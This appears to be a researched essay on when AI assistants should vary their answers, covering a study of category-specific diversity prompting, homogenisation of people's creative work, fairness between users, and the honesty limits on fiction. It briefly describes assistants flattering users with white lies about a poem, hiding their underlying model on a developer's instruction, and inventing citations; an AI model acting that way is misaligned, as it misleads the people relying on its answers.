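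The two groups' majority verdicts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. When language models judged the pairs using the category definitions, their verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the unguided group, compared with about 0.8 for the best general measure of diversity. Creative writing was the least clear-cut category. Labellers in the same group agreed with each other on it 74% of the time without a definition and 79% with one, compared with about 90% over all categories.

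The study is good evidence that the categories capture what people count as a difference. It provides little evidence about when people *want* a difference, because the labellers did not say which responses they preferred or whether they would have liked a second one.

### Classify the request, then vary the answer

The model first assigns the request to one of these categories, then gets an instruction on what may vary. For a story, it is told to use new creative elements, such as tone, genre or point of view. For a maths problem, it is told to use a different strategy and reminded that there is one correct answer. For a question with one right answer, it may change the wording slightly but must keep the answer the same.

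Jain and colleagues compared this with ordinary sampling and with general requests for "different" responses. They used 344 prompts and five models: GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With each method, the models produced five responses to each prompt, either all at once or one after another. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini counted how many of the five were meaningfully different, and the researchers averaged their counts. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o when it produced the responses one after another.

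| Kind of request | Ordinary sampling | "Generate a different response" | Category-specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Several right answers | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Random choice | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Open problem or design | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Creative writing | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
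| Advice or opinion | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The specific instruction increased variety most on tasks where variety is useful, and nearly eliminated it on tasks with only one right answer. Claude 4 Sonnet gained more variety than GPT-4o, reaching 4.6 different pieces out of five in creative writing and 2.5 different methods per maths problem. When asked for a metaphor about time, models tend to compare it to a river. A version of the method spread the three commercial models' responses to this request over an area 1.6 to 3.5 times as large on a map of their meanings.

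The most worrying result (first row) is that GPT-4o, given a general request for different responses, gave about two different answers to questions that have only one. The request was not the main cause, since GPT-4o already gave 2.1 under ordinary sampling. General requests produced only 1.2 to 1.6 different answers with Claude and 1.2 to 1.3 with Gemini, which gave 2.6 under ordinary sampling.

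Nearly all of these questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for leading models. GPT-4o answers fewer than 40% of them correctly, so much of the variation probably reflects gaps in the model's knowledge. When asked which project won a particular software award in 2014, it named Apache Hadoop in one response and Eclipse in another, so at least one answer was wrong. An instruction to keep the answer the same would have removed the disagreement without making either answer more likely to be correct, and would have hidden a useful sign of those gaps. Jain and colleagues checked accuracy separately and report that their method often matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling and sometimes improved on it.

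They also say that variety lowers quality only slightly if the measure of quality suits the task. They had models write a checklist for each prompt and score responses against it from 1 to 5. The average loss was small, but losses varied by category. When GPT-4o wrote all five responses at once with a category-specific instruction, its score fell from 4.78 to 4.45 for creative writing, from 4.41 to 3.39 for encyclopedia questions, and from 4.66 to 3.66 for open problems. Claude's losses were smaller but followed the same pattern.

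Part of this decline may be because the five responses had to share a limit of 1,024 tokens. When GPT-4o wrote them one after another without a shared limit, its score fell by about 0.4 points on encyclopedia questions and open problems, by 0.15 on creative writing, and not at all on questions with several right answers.

### When the model misreads the request

The method depends on the model choosing the right category. Among the commercial models, Claude chose the same category as the researchers for 86% of the prompts, Gemini for 84% and GPT-4o for 82%. Llama matched the researchers for 56% and Mistral for 46%. A few requests are ambiguous even to people. When two of the researchers sorted about 200 prompts by hand, they initially disagreed on 11.

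The dangerous mistake is to treat a factual question as open, because the model may then follow the instruction by giving several incompatible answers. GPT-4o seems to have made this mistake rarely. When it wrote its five responses at once, it gave only one answer to every question that had one right answer. Some other mistakes do little damage. If a model treats a story request as a request for advice, it will still offer variety, though perhaps of the wrong kind. If it treats a story request as a question with one right answer, the user gets an ordinary story.

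Because the mistakes are unequal, an assistant should need more evidence to treat a request as open than to treat it as factual. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that inviting variety does ten times as much harm on a factual question as it does good on an open one. If *p* is the probability that the request is open, variety is worthwhile only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10

which means that *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. When the assistant is less sure than that, it should answer normally. Jain and colleagues recommend something similar for requests outside their categories, where they would let the model fall back on its default behaviour.

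### When a risky answer is worth giving

Knowing what may vary does not settle whether a user is better off with a risky answer or a safe one. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A café owner asks for a name, and her satisfaction with it runs from 0 to 10. A safe name is worth 5 to her. A risky name has a 20% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 2, so its average value is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

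If the assistant gives only one name, it should give the safe one. Now suppose it offers five risky names, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which leaves a 0.67 chance that at least one is worth 10. The average value of the best name is then

0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 2 ≈ 7.4

Each name is as risky as before, and the whole gain comes from the owner being able to choose among them. The best of two risky names is worth 4.9 on average, slightly less than the safe name, and the best of three is worth 5.9.

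A mixed list is better still. With one safe name and four risky ones, the owner is sure of at least a 5 and has a 59% chance of finding a 10, so the average value of her choice is about 8.0.

These gains depend on the owner seeing the whole list. If a program puts the first name straight onto a website, nobody chooses among the names, so the average of 3.6 is what matters. The names must also differ enough to succeed or fail separately. Five puns on the word "brew" will all disappoint an owner who dislikes puns, and if the names always succeed or fail together, the best of them is worth no more than a single risky name. Five ordinary GPT-4o samples contained only 1.4 meaningfully different pieces of creative writing, so simply asking again would lose much of the benefit.

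The owner also has to recognise a good name. If she chooses at random from the five risky names, the average is again 3.6. If she sometimes finds the best name and otherwise chooses at random, she has to find it at least 37% of the time to match the safe name.

Finally, rejecting the other names must take her little effort. If the effort of considering each name is more than about 0.6 on the same scale, five risky names are worse than the single safe one.

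Factual questions usually don't meet these conditions. A list of Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Hobart contains Australia's capital, but it is less useful than "Canberra" alone. Someone who has to ask can't tell which city is right, and may rely on a wrong one before discovering the mistake.

Less likely answers can be useful even when a request has a right answer, if the user can easily identify it. Someone trying to remember a film's title may recognise it immediately in a list of five guesses, and a programmer can run several possible fixes for a bug and keep the one that works. The assistant should still make clear that its suggestions are guesses.

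### Requests that mix fact and invention

Jain and colleagues compared their categories with published lists of what people use ChatGPT and Claude for. Every text-based use fitted at least one category, but many fitted several. "Practical guidance", for instance, could be an open problem or a request for advice. With such a request, it helps to ask which parts of the answer the user can judge and what happens if they choose badly.

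**Gift advice.** Unusual ideas are welcome when someone wants a Mother's Day present, because they know their mother and can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion. But any facts in a suggestion still have to be correct. If the assistant proposes concert tickets, the concert has to exist and the date has to be right.

An assistant should narrow its suggestions to fit the details a user gives. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a book recommendation and specifies the language, the genre, their goals and what they already know. That person may need a narrower range of answers. Even an original suggestion has to meet those requirements, including being in a language the user can read.

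Sometimes the user wants only one answer. In one prompt from the tests by Jain and colleagues, a parent wanted a name for their Indian son and asked for a single suggestion because having several options made them anxious. Five daring names would be a poor reply, even if one of them were excellent. The assistant can still choose a less common name, but that name must have a good enough chance of success on its own. With the café numbers, a single risky name is a better choice than the safe one only if its chance of success is above 37.5%.

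A request for research hypotheses can call for unusual answers. Suppose a biologist asks why a drug that works in mice has failed in people. Unusual hypotheses are valuable here because she has probably thought of the usual ones, and she can reject many of the unusual ones just by reading them. But testing one in a laboratory may take months, so the assistant should offer a range of ideas and say how plausible it finds each one and why.

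An unusual hypothesis may be well supported, for example if it rests on a mechanism familiar in another field. It may also be a guess, but the assistant must not invent an experiment or any other evidence to support it.

A mathematician stuck on a proof can benefit from an approach that the assistant would rarely suggest. If it fails, the mathematician loses some time, and if it works, another expert or a proof-checking program can confirm the result. Such requests are close to ideal for unusual answers because very different methods can be judged by the same standard. The assistant must say, however, whether it is offering a complete proof or only an idea for one.

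If a student asks for a proof of the same result but can't yet spot a gap in an argument, the standard proof is probably a better place to start, because they can't recognise a good strategy among several. The assistant can offer an unusual proof once the student has the standard one to compare it with.

When someone asks for a treatment for an illness, the assistant should give the best-supported answer, whether or not it is the typical one. Patients usually can't tell from reading about a treatment whether it works, and trying one may harm them or delay better care.

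A question about treatment may still have several right answers. If doctors use three established treatments with different side effects, a patient deserves to hear about all three. The assistant can also be inventive in explaining a treatment or suggesting ways to remember a daily pill. But a pharmacologist who asks for untested compounds worth studying is asking for research hypotheses, even if the wording is nearly the same as a patient's.

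Some everyday problems have a milder version of the same difficulty. In one of the test prompts, a hotel guest must untangle a delicate necklace using things like hand cream, a fork, a toothpick and a hair dryer. The guest can easily read five ideas, but trying the wrong one could break the chain. A careful assistant would suggest the gentlest method first and warn about any that might do damage.

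### When to ask the user

An assistant that can't tell what someone wants can ask, but OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only when a person is taking part in the conversation. When a program will use the output, the model should produce what the instructions specify even if they are somewhat ambiguous. No person is there to choose a favourite from a list, so the assistant should normally give a reliable answer unless the developer has asked for variety.

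Even when a person can answer a question, it is often quicker to offer something if a wrong guess would do little harm. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user needs a tweet announcing a 40% discount on baked goods for Mother's Day. A good reply contains three drafts in different styles, followed by a question about whether the user wants to include anything about the brand. The user gets something usable immediately, and the assistant will probably learn more from their reaction than from an abstract question about tone.

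Asking first makes more sense when two readings of a request call for incompatible answers and the wrong one could cause trouble. Someone who asks for "a quote about courage for my speech" may want a real person's words or may be happy with a new line. An invented line could embarrass them if they mistook it for a historical quotation. The assistant can ask which they want, or it can write a new line and clearly label it as its own, which follows the rules against deception and saves a step.

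Someone who asks about poisons might be writing a crime novel or might have a sick child. The assistant should not guess that the request is fictional, because the novelist and the parent need different answers, and the parent needs one urgently. If it can't tell, it should give the emergency advice first and then ask what the question is for.

### One typical answer and one atypical answer

An assistant can offer two answers, the usual one and a less obvious one, instead of a single safe answer or a long list. In the café example, a safe name and a risky name together give the owner a choice worth 6 on average, compared with 5 for the safe name alone. She has only one extra name to read and can always fall back on the safe one.

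*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes varying the answer across separate responses from giving several perspectives within one response, and notes that current models tend to do the latter. When the assistant gives a pair of answers in one response, each user sees both. If it instead gave the usual name to one owner and the unusual name to the next, its answers would be just as varied overall, but neither owner would have a choice.

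Offering a conventional answer alongside an unusual one is most useful when someone may want to explore but hasn't said so. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that narrow answers are more of a problem when people are learning, comparing or looking for alternatives. For example, someone who asks how to structure a talk about climate change may be content with the standard order of causes, effects and solutions, but may also be glad to learn that they could start with one town's flood and work outwards. The assistant should say which structure is conventional and what could go wrong with the other, so that the user doesn't mistake an experiment for standard advice.

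An assistant shouldn't give two answers when the second would be false. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, offering Sydney alongside Canberra would wrongly suggest that the answer is in doubt. If the assistant is unsure of a fact, it can mention two possibilities, but it should choose them because the evidence supports them, not because they are unusual, and say which is more likely.

The assistant should also stop offering alternatives once the user asks for a change to what it has written. In OpenAI's example, the user sees the three tweets and then asks the assistant to mention free shipping on orders over $80. The good reply is a single tweet, based on one of the earlier drafts, with the shipping offer added.

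## When many people ask the same question

Suppose a hundred founders each ask an assistant to name a new software company, and each gets the name Brightpath. In any one conversation, Brightpath is a good answer because it is short, pleasant and easy to spell. But a company name has to distinguish the company from others, and it can't do that if a hundred companies share it. No founder can see the problem from their own conversation, and neither can a rater who scores conversations one at a time.

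The assistant can give most founders a unique name without knowing what it told the others. If it picked at random from 1,000 equally good names, each of 100 founders would have a 91% chance (0.999⁹⁹) of getting a name that none of the others received. With 100 names, the chance would be 37%. If the assistant gave one name 40% of the time, about 40 founders would share it, however varied the other names were.

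When researchers asked people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine participants who used ChatGPT independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", as Axios' *Study* (2025) reports. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that only 6% of the ideas in the ChatGPT group were unique, compared with 100% among people who worked without it. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

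### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence adventure story for young adults, set on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone, the second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. About 88% of the writers who could request an idea did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

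Doshi and Hauser defined usefulness as how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. They measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group.

| Change compared with unaided writers | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
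| Similarity to other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Readers found the assisted stories more novel, although the stories were more alike. Both can be true because each reader saw only six stories and judged them one by one. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained little.

Writers who could request five ideas from an AI produced better stories than those who could request one, but their stories were almost as similar to each other. Giving each user more options may therefore not add much variety across users if everyone's options come from the same narrow pool. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI, but the range of stories shrinks if they all use it.

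The experiment may overstate the effect on real users, because every request for an idea on a given topic used the same prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended it with 300 plots generated by ten AI personas. Writers who used these plots as inspiration produced stories that were about as diverse as those of people working alone. This suggests that much of the convergence came from giving everyone the same kind of help.

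### The effect across 19 studies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. AI use made people's work more alike by 0.334 standard deviations on average. If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen piece of assisted work would be closer to its peers than an unaided piece about 59% of the time, against 50% if AI made no difference.

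That is a small effect. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) had earlier estimated a much larger loss of diversity, 0.863 standard deviations, but it combined only six results. The newer estimate is more trustworthy because it combines ten times as many results, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that selective publication explains it.

The effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a specific problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of improving public transport, as opposed to listing creative uses for a paperclip. Naming a company in a particular industry is probably closer to the transport task. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI and that the effect occurs outside the laboratory, but only a few studies tested either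 point.

SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a larger analysis, from outside the laboratory, of writing style in more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, political speeches and Reddit stories. Variety in style dropped sharply when ChatGPT arrived and fell further where people used language models more. The timing suggests that chatbots contributed, but it can't rule out other causes.

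### Whether another assistant would help

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests that using different assistants would help the founders less than one might expect, because different models give similar answers. The study took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. On a scale where identical texts score 1, responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models produced the same nine words. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

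The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Responses to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor comparison because they don't share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Most of the similarity between models could therefore come from answering the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence is real but think the original comparison exaggerates it.

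Dolan describes firmer evidence from an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Individual models did at least as well as the average person, but the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separated what 18 models wrote from how they wrote it. On their scale, 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are as different as randomly paired answers to any of the requests. The models scored 0.91 for overall meaning but only 0.34 on a measure of shared wording, so they tend to express similar ideas in different words. That may be enough variety for founders who want a company name, but a hundred founders who asked for a business plan would still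 get much the same plan.

From 2024 to 2026, each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21. Switching assistants may therefore be becoming more useful, while asking the same one again is becoming less useful.

### Varying which true things an assistant says

Sameness matters for factual answers too, because there are far more true things to say about most topics than fit in one reply. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of factual claims that 27 models made about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic and used another model to split the responses into about 70 million claims. They grouped claims that meant the same thing and calculated an effective number of claims, like the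 effective number of comparisons in the metaphors about time. Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, they adjusted the samples to make them comparable.

The top 40 Google results for a topic contained an average of 3,110 effective claims. GPT-5, the most varied model, reached 2,621, so the web pages were 18.7% more varied. (The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% *less* varied, but the correct figure is about 16%.) Newer models made a wider range of claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, and the range grew further when models could consult web pages. Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones.

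Few people read 40 web pages, so the comparison is a poor guide to what one person learns. It applies better to a population in which each person reads one or two pages or asks a chatbot once. However, Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so some of the extra variety on the web could be error. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by counting only valid answers and explanations, and it still finds that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

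An assistant could widen the range of its answers without saying anything less likely to be true. Suppose it knows 500 facts about the Berlin Wall, is 99% sure of each, is well calibrated, and has room for ten in an answer. If it draws ten at random each time instead of always giving the same ten, its answers will be much less typical, but the expected number of errors per answer will still be 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

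Variety helps even when the assistant is wrong. If every student in a class gets the same ten facts and one is false, they all learn the same mistake, and comparing notes won't reveal it. If their answers differ, fewer students learn any particular mistake, and someone is more likely to question it.

An assistant will be less sure of obscure facts than of famous ones, so it should vary its answers only among facts it has equally good reason to believe. It should also include the essentials in every answer. A student who asks about the Berlin Wall needs to know that it divided the city from 1961 and opened in 1989, but the examples of escapes can differ from one student to the next.

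### What the assistant owes the person asking

The best company name for a founder can depend on what names other people receive, even if she doesn't care how varied those names are. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models this with the word game Scattergories, in which players score only for valid answers that nobody else gives. For a fish beginning with S, "salmon" is valid, but "snapper" may be better because fewer players will think of it.

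A simplified version of the model shows where this reply fails. Suppose the best available name is worth 10 to a founder if only she uses it, but 5 to each of two founders who share it. If the second-best name is worth 8, giving it to one of them makes both better off, since they get 10 and 8 instead of 5 and 5. If the second-best name is worth only 4, separate names still raise the total from 10 to 14, but the founder with the worse name loses 1, so she would rather share the better one. Raghavan proves that competition between users encourages variety, but less than would be best for everyone together.

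When two answers are equally good for a user, as is common with open-ended requests, the assistant can choose either without leaving her worse off. Giving her a clearly worse answer for the sake of variety does leave her worse off, while other people benefit. The assistant should do this only with a further justification, such as her having asked for something unconventional or agreed to take part in an experiment.

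*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, describes Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices" and recommends imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. Anthropic introduces this exercise mainly for requests that could be harmful, but it also applies to requests for company names. If 1,000 founders ask for a name, the best policy is to give them a wide range of good ones, even though no single conversation requires that variety. The document also warns against homogenising people's views.

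Another objection is that AI help raises average quality, as it did for Doshi and Hauser's writers, which may justify some sameness. It probably does for someone reading a single story. But a publisher choosing from a hundred submissions cares more about the best few and how they differ, and Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that AI ideas improved the very best stories. The personas experiment also suggests that some of the sameness is avoidable, though it addressed only diversity, not quality.

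People can also edit what an assistant gives them. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study had to do more than edit, because they could not copy and paste the AI's idea and wrote every sentence themselves. Their stories still converged, probably because the idea had already set the direction of the plot. Editing may do more for users who know what is typical and deliberately try to avoid it.

Finally, culture may resist sameness. The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi points out that new small-scale cultures kept emerging during globalisation even as the number of languages fell (reported in 刘 2026, *AI与人*). Many people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. This is a good reason to doubt that culture will become uniform, but people can only avoid what they notice. A founder may recognise an adjective that chatbots overuse, but she can't tell that 40 others received the same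 business idea.

### Where everyone should get the same answer

Varying answers between users is unfair when people in the same position have a claim to the same treatment. Suppose a teacher uses an assistant to grade two students' essays, which are equally good. Marks of 68 and 72 might each be defensible, but giving one student 68 and the other 72 for the sake of variety would be wrong. The assistant may still phrase its comments differently or pick different passages to praise.

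The same applies to advice about eligibility. Two people with the same income and family circumstances who ask whether they qualify for a housing benefit should get the same verdict and hear about the same conditions, deadlines and rights of appeal. Even when every answer is true, varying which facts the assistant mentions can do harm, because someone who doesn't hear about the right of appeal may lose money that the other person receives.

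One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a user could reasonably complain after seeing another user's answer. A founder who got Brightpath has little reason to complain if someone else got an equally good name, but a tenant who missed a deadline could reasonably complain if the assistant had mentioned it only to a neighbour. The founder could also reasonably complain if the assistant gave weaker names to people whose messages suggested a particular sex or nationality. Choosing randomly among equally good answers avoids this, provided that every user has the same chance of getting each one.

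## Where honesty limits invention

An assistant that varies which facts it gives about the Berlin Wall still chooses among statements it has good reason to believe. When it writes a story, it has every reason to know that many of its sentences are false. Novelists also write false sentences, and hardly anyone calls them liars. The reason they aren't liars also shows where an assistant has to stop inventing.

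### Why a story is not a lie

A *sincere assertion* is a statement that someone offers as true and on which the listener is entitled to rely. The philosopher John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, explained what a speaker takes on by making one. He compared a *New York Times* report about President Nixon's ideas on property tax with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a young lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both authors use nearly every word literally. But the reporter, Eileen Shanahan, is making assertions, and Searle gives four rules for those:

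1. The speaker commits herself to the truth of what she says.
2. She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it.
3. It must not already be obvious to both her and her audience.
4. She commits herself to believing it.

If Shanahan breaks a rule in her news report, a reader can complain that she was wrong, had no evidence, stated the obvious or lied. None of these complaints applies to Murdoch's novel. Murdoch has made no mistake if no such lieutenant ever stood in a Dublin garden, and readers can't demand evidence that one did.

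Searle concludes that Murdoch only pretends to make assertions, and that her pretence is harmless. It is like pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades, which deceives no one, rather than pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service. Authors and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion while the words keep their normal meanings. Someone who didn't know these conventions would mistake fiction for lying.

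The pretence theory once had many defenders and still has some, according to *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* (2022). An assistant needs only Searle's more modest point that storytellers don't vouch for the truth of their stories.

In Searle's view, nothing in the wording identifies a text as fiction. The same sentence about unemployment could appear in a newspaper or a comic novel, and only the author's intention to invoke the conventions of fiction makes it fictional. When an assistant writes the sentence, the user's request usually makes clear whether it is fiction, but if someone copies the sentence out of the conversation, new readers won't see that request.

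A work of fiction can also contain sincere assertions, which Searle identifies by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, but inventing Watson was not a mistake. Genre affects how much has to be true. A trip to an invisible planet in a microsecond fits *Slaughterhouse-Five* but would be absurd in a Holmes story.

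Unlike a fiction writer, someone who uses a metaphor means it seriously, though not literally. Searle's example is "Hegel is a dead horse on the philosophical market". An assistant that compares time to a sandwich is likewise making a serious point about time. If it writes "orders are flooding in" for a company with hardly any orders, it misleads investors, even if none of them expected a real flood.

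### Lying and misleading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of a lie. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. Novelists normally meet the first three conditions, but they don't intend readers to believe their statements.

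*Fictions that don't tell the truth* (Marsili, 2024) describes two rival explanations of why fiction isn't lying. The narrator of a Jorge Luis Borges story set in Babylon claims to have been a proconsul and a slave. Some philosophers think Borges isn't lying because he doesn't want readers to believe this, while others think it's because he never asserts it.

The two explanations differ on whether a novelist is lying if she wants readers to believe an invented story is a disguised account of real events. By the traditional definition she is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a "fiction lie". Marsili concludes that fictional statements are never lies, though they can mislead readers and spread historical misconceptions and harmful stereotypes.

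The disagreement matters little for an assistant, which should avoid misleading people whether or not it is technically lying. The word "intends" is harder to apply, because the traditional definition assumes a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and people disagree about whether a language model has either. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) avoids the problem by asking developers to prevent "negligent falsehoods", which are roughly false statements that the system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. An outsider can apply this standard to an assistant's factual claims without knowing what, if anything, the model intended.

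### OpenAI's rules on untrue statements

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the assistant from misleading users, developers or third parties. The rule covers both false statements and "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. The traditional philosophical definition of lying excludes omissions, so the rule prohibits more than lying in that sense.

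Only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override the duty not to lie, as with the rule against factual errors. OpenAI's example of an implicit override is a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which lifts the guideline against swearing. That request doesn't lift the duty not to lie, so an assistant playing a pirate still may not give a wrong answer to someone who sincerely wants to know the dose of a medicine.

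Telling a story isn't lying, so ordinary fiction needs no exemption from the rule against lying, even though people who ask for a bedtime story don't add that the assistant may say false things. OpenAI's rule on factual accuracy allows untrue statements where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", as in creative writing, role-play and counterfactual reasoning.

In OpenAI's main example, a user writing a satirical news article about the economy asks the assistant to make up government statistics. A good reply quotes an imaginary announcement by the Ministry of Finance that unemployment has fallen to 2.3% and inflation has dropped by 50%. It then offers more figures if the user explains what the article is about. OpenAI says this isn't lying when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

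The example is an easy one because the user wants satire and explicitly asks for invented figures. Either fact alone might seem to justify the reply. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks directly, Fred says it isn't sure. This user expects the truth, so only the developer's explicit instruction permits the answer. OpenAI accepts the reply but warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

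People don't normally expect the response to a creative request to be true, so an instruction like Fred's is unnecessary. But suppose a manager asks an assistant to make a quarterly sales report "more creative". Readers expect the figures in a sales report to be true, and the manager hasn't explicitly asked for false ones. The assistant can find a better opening, a clearer chart or an unusual comparison, but it shouldn't change the sales figures.

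OpenAI also bars white lies. If a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the assistant must not reassure him that she will. It may answer "how are you?" with a pleasantry, because that misleads nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws a similar distinction. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" is using a polite code, as long as the visitor understands it, but a husband who praises a dress he thinks is ugly wants his wife to believe him.

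People who share their own creative work often invite white lies. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McRib and fries in a hotel room. In the reply OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant praises the poem's mood and imagery but never mentions that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. In the better reply, the assistant is just as warm but points out the missing pattern and adds that modern haiku don't need it.

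In August 2026, OpenAI updated its *Model Spec* to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, though it acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. False premises are common in creative work, so if a user wants a comic sketch about the day Napoleon banned forks, the assistant can write it. But if a student asks why Napoleon banned forks, the assistant should say that it knows of no such ban.

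### Six difficult cases

Readers may mistake satire for news when its invented statistics are believable, such as an unemployment rate of 2.3%. The figure is harmless to the user who asked for it, but if the user posts the article, 5,000 people see it and 2% of them take it seriously, 100 people now believe something false about the economy. The assistant can reduce this risk by making the satire more obvious, for example by having a Ministry of Optimism announce unemployment of minus 4%, which is also funnier.

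Some users will ask for the same figures in the format of a news agency report, with every joke removed. The result would no longer work as satire and would make an effective hoax. The assistant should point this out and offer to restore the signs of satire, because a text meant to be believed is deceptive even if the user calls it satire.

Searle's question about mistakes is most useful for historical novels that include real people. *War and Peace* has invented lovers, but it is set in the real Russia and includes the real Napoleon. An assistant writing in this genre can invent what Napoleon says at dinner, but if it puts Waterloo in 1820, readers will call that an error, unless the user wants an alternative history. When the user asks which parts really happened, the assistant is no longer writing fiction and must answer truthfully, including by admitting when it isn't sure.

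Fiction about living people needs more care. A scene where a serving minister takes a bribe may leave readers thinking the minister is corrupt, even if they know the dialogue is invented. An assistant can usually offer a fictional minister instead, with little change to the plot. If the story needs the real minister, the assistant should keep to the public record on any point that could damage them, or make the invention impossible to miss.

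OpenAI wants the assistant to argue for one side when asked, for example in an essay in favour of limiting city buildings to three storeys. Such an essay isn't deceptive just because it is one-sided, since the user asked for one side and knows there is another. But readers will still take its factual claims as true, so a claim that people in low buildings are 30% less lonely must come from a real finding.

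True sentences can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. An essay can mislead in the same way by saying that no study has linked tall buildings to happiness when nobody has studied the question. The assistant should leave that sentence out. If the user later asks whether the essay is right, the assistant should give its honest assessment rather than keep arguing the essay's case.

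An assistant that offers a speculative hypothesis makes the same commitments as a person who does. Someone who suggests that a drug might fail in people because of a difference in gut bacteria is claiming that the idea is worth considering, not that it is true. She also implies that she knows of no result that has already refuted it.

OpenAI shows how to word such an answer using the question of why one company wants to buy another. A good reply separates the motives that reports suggest from other possible motives, and says that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects a reply that states a motive as fact, and also one that only says everything is speculation. An assistant therefore can't meet its duty of honesty by refusing to speculate.

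The expectation of truth still applies to citations in a factual report. A citation tells readers where to find the evidence, so an invented one makes the writer appear to meet Searle's second rule when she can't, even if the claim it supports is true. Readers who trust the citation will be more confident in the claim than they should be, and those who check it will waste their time.

An assistant that remembers a finding but not its source should say so, search for the source or leave a visible gap. OpenAI's general advice is to omit uncertain details that aren't essential. The assistant can still invent a book for a scholar in a novel to cite. It can also make up references for a designer testing a page layout, preferably with obviously fake titles such as "Placeholder Article One".

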